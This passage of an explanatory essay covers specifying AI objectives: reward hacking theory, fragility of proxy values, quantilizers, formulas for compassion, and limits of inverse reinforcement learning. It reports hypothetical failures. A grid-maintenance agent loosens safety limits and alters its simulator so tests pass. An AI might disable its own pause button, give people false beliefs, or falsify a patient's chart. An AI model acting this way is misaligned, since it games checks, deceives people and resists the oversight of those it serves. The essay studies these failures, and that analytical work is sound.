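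Neth objects that H would have to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and if she could do that she would hardly need a proxy. He considers the less demanding rule of stopping when things get worse. H then only has to know whether her true utility is rising or falling, but the effects of R's work may appear late, or something else may have caused the change. With either rule, a precise specification would also have to state how often H reviews the objective, how far R may change the world between reviews, and what counts as evidence that things have got worse. Both rules assume that R lets H intervene.

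### When does improving the proxy lower the true return?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, drop the assumptions about resources and ask when optimising a proxy could make things worse at all. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π. A proxy and a true reward function are hackable if there are two permitted policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

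"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the robot's owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, and the robot must either clean a room or leave it, the pair is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less.

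That safety disappears once the robot may randomise:

| Policy | Proxy | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Attic for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Attic with probability 0.9, kitchen for certain | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy and nearly halves the true return.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite Markov decision process. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. Its expected return is a weighted sum of those coordinates, with the rewards as weights, so each reward function has one direction in which return rises fastest. Policies that randomise fill a solid region, and from any point inside it, a small enough move in any direction stays in the region. If two reward functions have different directions, some small move raises the return on one and lowers it on the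 other. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one function gives every policy the same return. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum are considered, because they also fill a solid region.

Restricting R to a finite list of policies does help, because every true reward function then has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently but still distinguishes between some of them. H can find one by gradually changing the true function until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. Replacing a preference with a tie does no harm. But H can only do this if she already knows the true function. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a narrower guarantee that covers only two policies, a reference policy and the one that is optimal for the corrected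 proxy. If the second scores higher on the corrected proxy, it is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward function. Either way, a precise specification would have to include the list of permitted policies.

Unhackability is a very strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy and a true reward count as a hackable pair even if the only problem is a policy that scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward, such as one that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy also doesn't always lead to hacking. They cite experiments with deliberately flawed proxies in which optimisation caused reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard clearly too restrictive and argues that a good definition needs a threshold of true reward below which the result counts as hacking.

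### Almost right almost everywhere

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* uses such a threshold, η, and a parameter k for optimising power. The agent starts with a probability for each state of the world. At k = 0 these probabilities stay the same. As k rises, the expected value of the agent's function g never falls, and in the limit all the probability goes to states where g is at or near its maximum. g is η-catastrophic if the expected value of the human function f ends up at η or below, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimisation.

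One of the paper's examples is an agent that sets two railway switches. Letting both trains go straight is worth 0.9 to humans, and turning one of them is worth 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which. If both turn, they crash, which is worth 0. The agent has the first three values right but gives the crash 1.0. Suppose that at first a crash has a probability of 1 per cent and the other three states 33 per cent each. One optimiser in the paper multiplies each state's probability by e^(kg) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The expected human value is then:

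| Optimising power k | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected human value | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

The paper's theorems concern how accurate g must be to rule out such cases. Suppose the world is finite, f and g score each state from 0 to 1, and training guarantees that they differ in at most a fraction β of states. If humans consider no state perfect, a fully catastrophic g can meet this guarantee whenever β allows even one wrong state. If they consider some states perfect, a fully catastrophic g must be wrong about all of those and one more, so a larger β can still rule it out.

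In a continuous world, training guarantees that f and g rarely differ by more than a small tolerance. A catastrophic g can satisfy this guarantee however strict it is, because g can match f everywhere except in a very thin spike at the worst state.

The third theorem covers any proxy g that rises with every attribute humans value but trades them off differently, as x + 0.99y does. If the feasible attribute values are bounded, an η-catastrophic g of this kind exists exactly when some state on the frontier is worth η or less to humans. The frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. For H, these are the plans that use the whole battery, and the worst of them is worth 10. Including every attribute therefore keeps R from wasting battery, but R may still divide it badly.

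All three results show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not how likely they are. Estimating that would require a probability distribution over the functions that training produces. The paper concedes that the thin spike is not a natural error and that machine learning tends to favour simple functions. *Take Goodhart Seriously* says the plausible default is that, under strong optimisation, true utility falls as the proxy rises. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) more cautiously says that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment, and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce true value.

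There is reason to expect even ordinary errors in a proxy objective to cause damage. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) explains that an optimiser tends to choose options whose value the proxy has overestimated, so a proxy can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the option chosen. In language models, strong optimisation also favours outputs unlike those in the evaluator's training data, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

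*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example of an ordinary mistake. The true reward is M for reaching a final goal, and the proxy also gives M/20 for each step spent at an intermediate stage. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in a state that earns little, so staying at the intermediate stage earns more per step. An agent that maximises average proxy reward therefore never moves on to the goal.

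One possible response to the results in the table is to optimise less hard, and *Fragility of Value* recommends research on quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer needs a base distribution P over options and a fraction q. It ranks the options by the proxy and draws at random, in proportion to P, from the top fraction q. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives this procedure in closed form. No option can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under P. In the railway junction example, q = 0.34 gives a 3 per cent chance of a crash and an expected value of 0.87, while at q = 0.01 the trains always crash.

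H therefore has to specify P and q, and to choose q well she needs some idea of how often P leads to disaster. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also expects that limiting optimisation would weaken an agent's planning too uniformly to be worthwhile. It considers it more promising to ignore outcomes beyond a set time horizon during training, so that the agent has no incentive to develop long schemes for gaining reward. The specification would then have to state the horizon.

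### How much would a safe objective have to contain?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information H would have to give R. In their model, R forms a proxy from this information, learns how the world works, and then picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward depends only on the outcome, and the proxy never changes.

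They compare the result with two baselines. The first, V₀, is the best expected value of a policy chosen without information about the world or H's wishes. A robot following such a policy will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second, V̄, is the best that R can do for H by skilfully optimising a reward function unrelated to hers. In the cases that concern them, V̄ is close to zero, because a world rearranged for an arbitrary purpose is unlikely to suit her. They count an expected value below some threshold V† between the two baselines as a catastrophe.

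One example is an agent that maintains software for a power grid and whose objective is to have fewer outages and pass simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could correct the objective after spotting this, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

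Their first theorem is that, to avoid catastrophe, H must convey at least this many bits:

(1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here p is the average probability with which a capable R could bring about the outcome that is easiest to attain, and σ̄ measures how much the true reward varies around V̄. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities, and is roughly proportional to the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/p is roughly the number of safe outcomes H would have to list, since most will turn out to be unattainable.

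For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that H might have to describe millions or billions of them. The conclusion depends heavily on such figures. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. The theorem gives only a lower bound, so the true requirement could be much higher.

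The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so R learns nothing about Tuesday from learning that H hates waking at three on Monday. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups, with the same reward for every outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound may stay just as large, because if similar outcomes are possible or impossible together, a whole group is no easier to attain than one outcome. But the rewards of different groups are still independent, so the theorem does not apply if people's values follow general patterns that R can learn from a few cases.

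Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts the idea of a fixed maximiser because no physical computer could evaluate a complete utility function over all real-world outcomes. This limits how closely a real system could match R in these models, though a crude proxy such as the number of outages is easy to compute.

The third theorem by Marklund and colleagues supports keeping R close to known behaviour. R now chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

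λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P ‖ P₀)

P₀ is an even spread over the best uninformed policies, the second term penalises R for departing from it, and λ is the optimisation pressure. Developers use a similar penalty when training language models. However little H can convey, R can do better than V₀ with some proxy and some λ above zero, provided that the policies in P₀ are not always equally good. This result is called Goldilocks' law. It shows that a suitable λ exists but not how to find it, so H would have to specify both P₀ and λ. If λ is too high, the original danger returns.

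All three theorems concern a proxy fixed before R learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect R to do better if it can ask H about outcomes it is unsure of and revise the proxy as it works. They leave open when that would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

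## What would a formula for compassion have to contain?

A person can check whether a floor is clean by looking at it. Much of what people want from a capable system is harder to define. Compassion is a good test case because most people know roughly what the word means, but there is no agreed function for it.

### What the word covers

According to *Compassion without Cognitivism* (Kurth, 2019), philosophers who disagree about compassion still agree that someone who feels it sees another person as suffering, finds this unpleasant, and has some tendency to help. In psychology, Gu, Cavanagh and colleagues (2017), in *An empirical examination of the factor structure of compassion*, tested a definition with five elements: recognising suffering, understanding that all humans suffer, feeling moved by the person's distress, tolerating the discomfort this brings, and acting or wanting to act to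 relieve the suffering. The editorial *Expanding the Science of Compassion* quotes the psychologist Paul Gilbert's definition of compassion as a sensitivity to suffering combined with a commitment to alleviate and prevent it. If the formula includes prevention, R also has to count suffering that hasn't happened yet.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has a more demanding account, in which compassion is the judgment that someone's suffering is serious, that the sufferer did not deserve it, and that it affects one's own goals. Kurth argues that this judgment is neither necessary nor sufficient for compassion. A nurse may believe that a mass shooter deserves his wounds and still treat him with compassion. Kurth bases this case on the nurse who treated the Pittsburgh synagogue gunman. And someone with family roots in Kansas may judge that a tornado there caused serious and undeserved suffering,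 yet feel only anger. The dispute over "undeserved" matters for a formula because it determines whether R should care less about people who brought their troubles on themselves, such as a smoker with cancer.

*Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being* (Graves and Compson, 2024) applies the five elements to AI in healthcare. Programs can already estimate emotions from faces, voices and posture, though they often need context to interpret them. Understanding that everyone suffers should keep a system from relieving one patient by greatly increasing the suffering of others. The elements that involve feeling are more contentious. Some researchers argue that an AI without full empathy would behave like a sociopath, while others hold that the motivation to act matters more than the feeling. A formula for R's conduct can cover noticing and acting without settling whether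 R feels anything.

### Five variables and two people

To turn the definition into a formula, someone has to fill in at least five variables:

| Variable | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Who can suffer | People R knows, strangers, animals, people not yet born |
| How R measures their welfare (w) | What they report, how they look, or a theory of what is good for them |
| How much each one counts (α) | Equally, or more for those who are worse off, closer or less to blame |
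| What help R may give | Anything that works, or only what the person agrees to |
| What becomes of their own choices (n) | How many options they have left, or whether R does what they asked |

Human compassion is a poor guide to the weights. Kurth cites evidence that people feel more compassion for those who are near them, perhaps because it evolved from the bond between parent and child. Nussbaum (2001), in *Compassion*, quotes Adam Smith's example of a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. He makes some melancholy remarks and sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake if he knew he was about to lose his little finger. A formula can correct this bias by giving everyone the same α, but it then no longer represents compassion as people feel it.

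The last variable reflects an old objection to compassion. In Nussbaum's account, the Stoics held that compassion insults its recipient because it treats her as a victim rather than an agent who can choose. They also believed that losing one's health or children hardly matters, which few people accept today. But one can reject that belief and still worry that relieving a person's suffering may reduce her agency.

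Suppose R works in a care home with two residents. Ann is in pain, and her welfare is −4 on a scale where 0 is neither good nor bad. Ben is content, at 6. Each has five things they could do this afternoon, and R has time for one act:

| Act | Ann's reported welfare | Ben's reported welfare | Total welfare | Ann's options | Ben's options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
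| Delight Ben | −4 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Help Ann | −1 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Sedate Ann | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

R delights Ben if it maximises total welfare, helps Ann if it maximises the number of options, and sedates Ann if it minimises reported suffering. All three rules sound benevolent when stated in words, and researchers have published formulas that resemble each of them.

### Adding up other people's rewards

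In Hewson (2024), *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, kindness is the motivation to maximise the reward of one target person. The paper proposes a way to train a language model on this. The model answers a message, writes the reply it thinks the other person would give, and then swaps the names, so that it learns from the reward that person would have received. A second paper, *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (Hewson, 2024), extends the objective to every individual the system knows of:

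maximise the sum, over all known individuals, of E[ their discounted future reward ]

In the care home this is the total, so R delights Ben. The formula doesn't refer to suffering, so six extra points for Ben, who is content, outweigh three for a woman in pain.

If Ann is the only target and R treats her reported welfare as her reward, R sedates her. Hewson could reply that people's reward functions already include autonomy and freedom, so Ann's true reward under sedation would be below 0. But R would need to know her reward function, and the proposed method estimates it from R's own. Hewson accepts that R therefore assumes people's reward functions match its own. Hewson also accepts that a target might ask R to be unkind to a third party.

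Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, make the weights explicit. R keeps the reward for its own task and adds other people's expected returns, each multiplied by a "caring coefficient":

α₁ × (R's own reward) + α₂ × (person 2's expected return) + α₃ × (person 3's expected return) + …

They tested this in a simulated workshop where two agents each have to make a box and there is only one key. With α₁ = 1, the first agent's behaviour depends on α₂ as follows:

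| α₂ | What the first agent does | Its reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. If the first agent returns the key, it loses 1 point and saves the second agent 90, so even a very small coefficient is enough to make returning it worthwhile. If the first agent lets the other go first, it loses 8 points and saves the other 8, which is worthwhile only if it cares more about the other agent than about itself.

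In the care home, if R gives Ben a weight of 1 and Ann a weight of α, and ignores its own reward, delighting Ben scores 12 − 4α, helping Ann scores 6 − α, and sedating her scores 6. R delights Ben if α is below 1.5 and sedates Ann if it is higher. No positive α makes R help Ann, because sedating her leaves Ben just as well off as helping her does and gives her a better reported score. Raising α therefore doesn't correct a bad measure of how Ann is doing. If H forbids sedation, R helps Ann once α exceeds 2.

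*Be Considerate* also includes other ways of combining the returns. One counts only the person who would end up worst off, which again leads to sedation unless H forbids it. Another penalises R for leaving people worse off than they were at the start, but gives no credit for leaving them better off. Under this rule, all four acts in the care home score the same, including doing nothing, so R is harmless but not compassionate.

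A large coefficient for one person can also hurt others. In another example, an agent's shortest route crosses someone's garden. With a coefficient of 1 for the gardener, the agent walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it takes a penalty of 50 to build a fence, and a third agent then has to take the long way too. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, that they haven't shown how to get realistic estimates of other people's returns, and that someone could use the same coefficients to make a system harm people on purpose.

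### Keeping people's options open

Another approach is to give Ann more ways to pursue her goals, whatever they are. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, train a helper to do this for another agent, the leader, without telling the helper what the leader wants. They reason that being able to reach many future states is useful for most goals. The helper maximises the leader's discounted future choice, which they measure in three ways:

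| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Discrete choice | The number of states the leader can reach within n steps |
| Entropic choice | The entropy of the leader's state after n steps, which is high when many states are about equally likely |
| Immediate choice | The entropy of the leader's next action |

In the first experiment, the leader wants an apple behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. A helper that looks far enough ahead goes to the switch and stays there. In the second, the apple is at the closed end of a corridor, and the leader needs only a clear path. A helper that looks far enough ahead keeps out of the way, but one that looks only a short way ahead can block the entrance, because the leader has fewer possible moves inside a corridor than in the open.

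The method also worked in two more complex games. In a game where two agents have to cooperate to collect apples, the leader did about as well with this helper as with one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader better than helpers trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because choice provides feedback at every step, while the reward changes mainly when the leader gets caught. They give no guarantee that more choice will serve the leader's goals.

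Surgery is similar to the blocked corridor. An operation under anaesthetic takes away Ann's options for two hours but may give her many more next week. A helper that considered only the next two hours would prevent the operation.

The entropy measures are also higher when a person is undecided. Suppose R can offer Ann eight options. She would choose a visit from her daughter with probability 0.93 and each of the other seven with probability 0.01, so the entropy of her choice is about 0.56 bits. If R instead offers her five dull options and she is equally likely to choose any of them, the entropy is 2.32 bits, so R would offer the dull options.

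Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid this problem by considering many goals a person might have and estimating how likely she would be to achieve each one if she had it. Her power, in bits, is

W = log₂ X, where X is the sum over possible goals of (probability of achieving the goal)^ζ

With ζ = 2, the value in their experiment, reliable options count for more. A choice between two certain outcomes gives a person one bit of power, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives none. R also assumes that people make mistakes. If each option serves a different goal, the best number to offer is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the right one. For β = 2 this is about six, so eight options would be too many for Ann.

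R adds up 1/X for every person and tries to keep the sum small. (The full formula also raises the sum to a power slightly above 1, to discourage trading power now against power later.) If every option in the care home is certain, the sum is 0.4 when R does nothing or delights Ben, 0.325 when it helps Ann, and 1.2 when it sedates her. R therefore helps Ann. If R simply added up everyone's options, it would prefer to sedate Ann if this gave Ben thirteen options. With this formula, R would still help Ann however many options sedating her gave Ben, because Ann's term alone would be 1, which is already more than 0.325.

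In all five training runs of a small simulation, a robot trained on this objective fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved aside for a person, without guessing what the person wanted. Heitzig and Potham also work out what R would do in other situations, and some of the results are less welcome. R might give people false beliefs about each other if the truth would make them less able to reach their goals. It might disable its own pause button if it considers itself very helpful. It would give someone the means to harm herself only if it expected her not to use them.

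This objective mostly leaves out suffering. Being free of pain is one of many goals Ann might have, and the formula gives it no more weight than any other event of equal probability. Otherwise, her pain affects the objective only if it stops her from doing things.

### Distress as an error signal

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, combine Buddhist ethics with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to reduce the mismatch between what its model predicts and what it observes. Free energy, F, measures that mismatch. Their formula for "boundless care" is

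F = ∫ q(s, w, u) ln [ q(s, w, u) / ( p(o | s, w, γ_w) p(s, w | u) p(u) ) ] ds dw du

Here s is the system's own state, w is other people's well-being, u is the system's course of action and o is what it observes. The function q represents its current beliefs and p its model of the world. The parameter γ_w sets the weight given to evidence about others' well-being, and is high for signs of distress. The formula is meant to make R treat Ann's distress as an error to correct, much as it would treat a threat to itself.

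The formula omits an important part, a preference for high well-being over low. A high γ_w makes R respond strongly to evidence about Ann's well-being, but the preference has to come from the model p, for example from an expectation that the people around R are well. R could also reduce a mismatch between what it expects and what it observes by relieving Ann's pain, sedating her so that the signal disappears, no longer looking at her, or learning to expect her to be in pain.

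*Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* describes a related failure, "dumb compassion", in which someone is driven to help but doesn't understand the causes of the distress. As a safeguard, it recommends that benevolent goals cover many timescales, so that the system can accept some suffering for a longer-term good, as parents do when raising a child. But no term in the formula expresses this recommendation.

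### Connecting the symbols to Ann

All these formulas need some way to get from the real Ann to a number. The link between a symbol and the thing it stands for is called grounding. The forum post *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* asks how anyone could give a machine even a foolish goal, such as a utility of 1 if you have coffee and 0 otherwise. Defining "having coffee" by the positions of atoms looks as hopeless as defining "cat" by the values of pixels. Stating the goal in English requires a machine that already turns English sentences into goals and pursues them. If the machine is trained with feedback instead, nobody has specified the function in advance. The problem doesn't arise for a game like Go, because the game is itself a formal system.

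Suffering is harder to define than coffee. Graves and Compson provisionally define it as an unpleasant or anguishing experience of the actual or threatened loss of some aspect of one's self. The definition is careful, but "anguishing" and "aspect of one's self" also need grounding.

Even a good link can break when R learns more. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers agents whose goals refer to the states or objects in their model of the world. If such an agent replaces its model, the goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent cannot plan until it resolves this. Suppose R's first model gives Ann a single quantity called distress, and a better model has two, how strong her pain is and how much she minds it. If a drug leaves the pain as it was but stops her minding it, the old formula doesn't determine whether she is still in distress. H could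 forbid R to change its model, but then R could never improve on its first understanding of pain. De Blanc argues that such agents need a well-defined procedure for carrying their goals over to a new model.

The link can also break because R changes the measurement. Sedation scored 0 because a sleeping Ann reports no pain. R could get the same score by editing her chart or by pressing her to say that she feels fine. Reading her face instead of using her reports doesn't help much, since she also looks calm when sedated. R could also change what she wants, which raises separate problems.

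A better approach is to score R's estimate of how Ann really is, so that R gains nothing from a report it knows to be false. But the score then depends on the accuracy of R's model. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, which they call "wishful thinking".

R could even improve its score by changing who counts. Hewson's second formula covers the individuals R knows of, so R could raise its total by not finding out about people who are badly off. A formula that counts only suffering gives its best possible score to a world with nobody in it. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, each person adds a positive term to a sum that R minimizes. If the list of people is fixed, this protects them, because a death takes away someone's options and so worsens the score. If the list can change, each birth worsens the score, and R can improve it by deciding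 that someone is not human. Heitzig and Potham say that population ethics and identifying who counts as human could become problems in very large settings, as with any other approach to alignment.

### A formula or a description?

One response to these difficulties is to give up on writing the formula. The post about coffee suggests that if nobody can specify such a function, making an AI friendly depends on how people train it and what values it picks up. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues go further, arguing that no values hold in every context, so a system should treat its goals as provisional. In their experiment, written prompts that asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to reflect on contemplative principles improved its score on a safety benchmark.

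In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI should support human flourishing, which they describe as many goods with trade-offs between them. They warn that systems can become paternalistic if they treat well-being as a single objective to maximise rather than as a domain in which people direct their own lives. In their view, a user may authorise a system to hold her to her long-term goals, but nobody else should set those goals for her.

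The case for writing a formula anyway is that words can hide disagreements. Suppose H tells R to relieve suffering and respect people's choices. Few people would object, but nobody could predict from this whether R will sedate Ann. Compare a rough formula:

score = sum over people of [ min(w, 0) + κ × log₂ n ]

The score subtracts suffering (welfare below zero), ignores welfare above zero, and adds κ for each doubling of a person's options. Ben's part of the score is the same whatever R does. Ann's part is −4 + 2.3κ if R delights Ben, −1 + 3κ if it helps her, and 0 if it sedates her. R therefore helps Ann if κ is more than 1/3, and otherwise sedates her.

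Now suppose Ann is dying, her welfare is −10, and only sedation can relieve her pain. She still has five options, so leaving her awake scores −10 + 2.3κ, and R refuses to sedate her if κ is above about 4.3. Anyone who thinks R should help in the first case and sedate in the second needs a κ between those two values. The formula also leaves out what Ann asked for. She might want to stay awake to say goodbye to her family, and counting her options doesn't capture that wish, so the formula needs a separate rule about consent.

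These views conflict less than they seem to. The objections are strongest against giving such a formula to a powerful optimiser, which may sacrifice whatever the formula omits, as sedation sacrifices Ann's options. But a system that learns compassion from examples or a written description must still decide whether to sedate Ann, and its behaviour will imply some trade-off between her pain and her freedom. A rough formula helps testers find that trade-off. They can vary how much pain Ann is in, how many options she would lose and whether she has asked for sedation, and record where the system's decision changes.

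## Can the objective be inferred from human behaviour?

H may be unable to write down how much pain is worth bearing to keep one's options open, yet she makes that trade-off whenever she looks after someone. R could watch her choices and work out which objective would explain them. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function, given a Markov decision process without its rewards and somebody's optimal behaviour in it.

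R could also copy H. But a copy of her behaviour is little use in a flat with a different layout, or for a task that R can do better than she can, whereas a reward function still gives R something to aim for. Alignment requires the inferred rewards to match what the person really wants, but engineers who only want a good copy don't need that match, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

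### Choices as noisy evidence

People slip, so R cannot treat everything H does as optimal. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), treat each choice as evidence instead of proof. R starts with a prior over θ, the unknown parameters that fix H's reward function, and assumes that in state s she takes action a with probability

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a, θ)) ÷ (sum of exp(β Q(s, a′, θ)) over every available action a′)

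Q is the expected return if H takes the action now and acts as well as possible from then on. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably she picks the best action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best one. This noisy-choice model is also known as Boltzmann rationality.

Suppose R thinks H is equally likely to care most about quiet or about clean floors. R starts vacuuming, and H switches it off. Switching it off is better by 1 than letting it run if she wants quiet, and worse by 1 if she wants clean floors.

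| β | Chance she switches it off if she wants quiet | Chance if she wants clean floors | R's posterior that she wants quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% | 99% |

After one press of the switch, R is either fairly sure of H's goal or almost certain, depending on the value of β it assumed in advance. At β = 1, H would have to switch the vacuum off five times to make R as sure as one press makes it at β = 5. If H wanted clean floors and had pressed the switch by accident, R would be 99 per cent sure of the wrong goal at β = 5.

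Her choices cannot reveal β and the strength of her preferences separately, because the formula contains only their product. Someone who chooses quiet 73 per cent of the time may have β = 1 and a preference of strength 1, or β = 5 and a preference of strength 0.2.

The model also assumes that H tries to maximise her reward and that her policy stays the same, which excludes people who are still experimenting or who act to teach R. R averages the reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and follows the best policy for that average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this minimises R's expected loss. In simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method estimated the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's did, and acting on its estimates led to a smaller loss.

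### What behaviour leaves open

Ng and Russell recognised that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives their test for whether a policy is optimal when rewards depend only on the state. In every state, the policy's action must lead to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to. If every reward is zero, every state is worth zero, so every policy passes.

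Ng and Russell suggest choosing the candidate reward function under which H's policy beats the others by the most. This rule suits noisy behaviour badly because, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it treats whatever H did as clearly better than every alternative. The noisy-choice model doesn't need such a rule to exclude the zero reward, since under that reward H would choose at random.

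It cannot exclude shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ be 10 in H's kitchen and 0 everywhere else, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. H gets an extra 9 for entering the kitchen, −1 for each step she stays and −10 for leaving. After discounting, these cancel however long she stays, so an H who loves entering kitchens and hates leaving them behaves exactly like an H who doesn't care about kitchens. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that richer data on her behaviour in the same environment would not help tell them apart. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite models to much more general ones.

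We also can't tell from behaviour how a reward is divided among an action's possible results. Suppose H's choices show that the bus, which is on time nine days in ten, is worth 5 more to her than walking. She might value a punctual bus at 6 and a late one at −4, or a punctual one at 105 and a late one at −895, since both pairs average 5 over ten days.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what R cannot learn about the reward function from each kind of data, even with an unlimited amount, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The table ignores impossible steps and assumes that R knows β wherever choices are noisy.

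| Data | What R still cannot tell |
|---|---|
| The full policy of an optimal person | Any difference in rewards that keeps the same actions best |
| The full policy of a noisy chooser | Shaping, and the division among an action's results |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping, if Φ is the same in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of any pieces of trajectories | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of any pieces | The scale, and in some environments everything but the order and sign of the rewards |
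| Choices between lotteries over trajectories | The scale, and shaping if Φ is the same in every starting state |

R learns more from noisy comparisons than from error-free ones. If H prefers A to B 73 per cent of the time and C to D 99 per cent of the time, R can infer that H's preference for C over D is almost five times as strong as H's preference for A over B. If H never erred, H would pick A and C every time, and R would learn only the order of the options in each pair, which is not enough for decisions under risk. But noisy comparisons have this advantage only if people's errors have exactly the form that the model assumes. The same assumption matters when developers train language models on people's ratings.

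Shaping and the hidden division are harmless while R stays in the environment where it learned, because they don't change which policy is best there. Suppose R moves to a city where buses are on time 89 per cent of the time. The bus is worth 4.9 more than walking if H values a punctual bus at 6 and a late one at −4, but 5 less than walking if the values are 105 and −895. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's transition probabilities change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any value. Their proof requires rewards that can depend on an action's result, as H's do here.

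Watching H in two different cities would help. If R also learns that she values the bus at 1 in a city where half the buses are late, only 6 and −4 fit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that data from several environments guarantee a transferable reward if the transition probabilities differ in the right way, even when the data don't fully identify the reward.

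### Values or mistakes?

So far, R has known how H's choices depend on her rewards. Suppose she scrolls on her phone until two in the morning most nights. She may value scrolling more than sleep, or she may value sleep more and be bad at stopping. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that R cannot infer both her values and her errors from her behaviour.

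They describe a person as a pair (p, r), where r is a reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The pair fits H if p(r) is the policy she follows. To make the problem as easy as possible, they let R know her policy perfectly, including what she would do in situations that have never come up. Even so, all of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about H |
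|---|---|---|
| Mostly sensible, but bad at stopping | Sleep is worth more than scrolling | She would welcome help putting the phone down |
| Rational | 1 for whatever H does, 0 for anything else | She has never made a mistake |
| Indifferent: does what H does, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Anti-rational: always takes the worst action | −1 for whatever H does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does, and does it anyway |

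More environments would not help here, because the pairs agree about what H would do in all of them.

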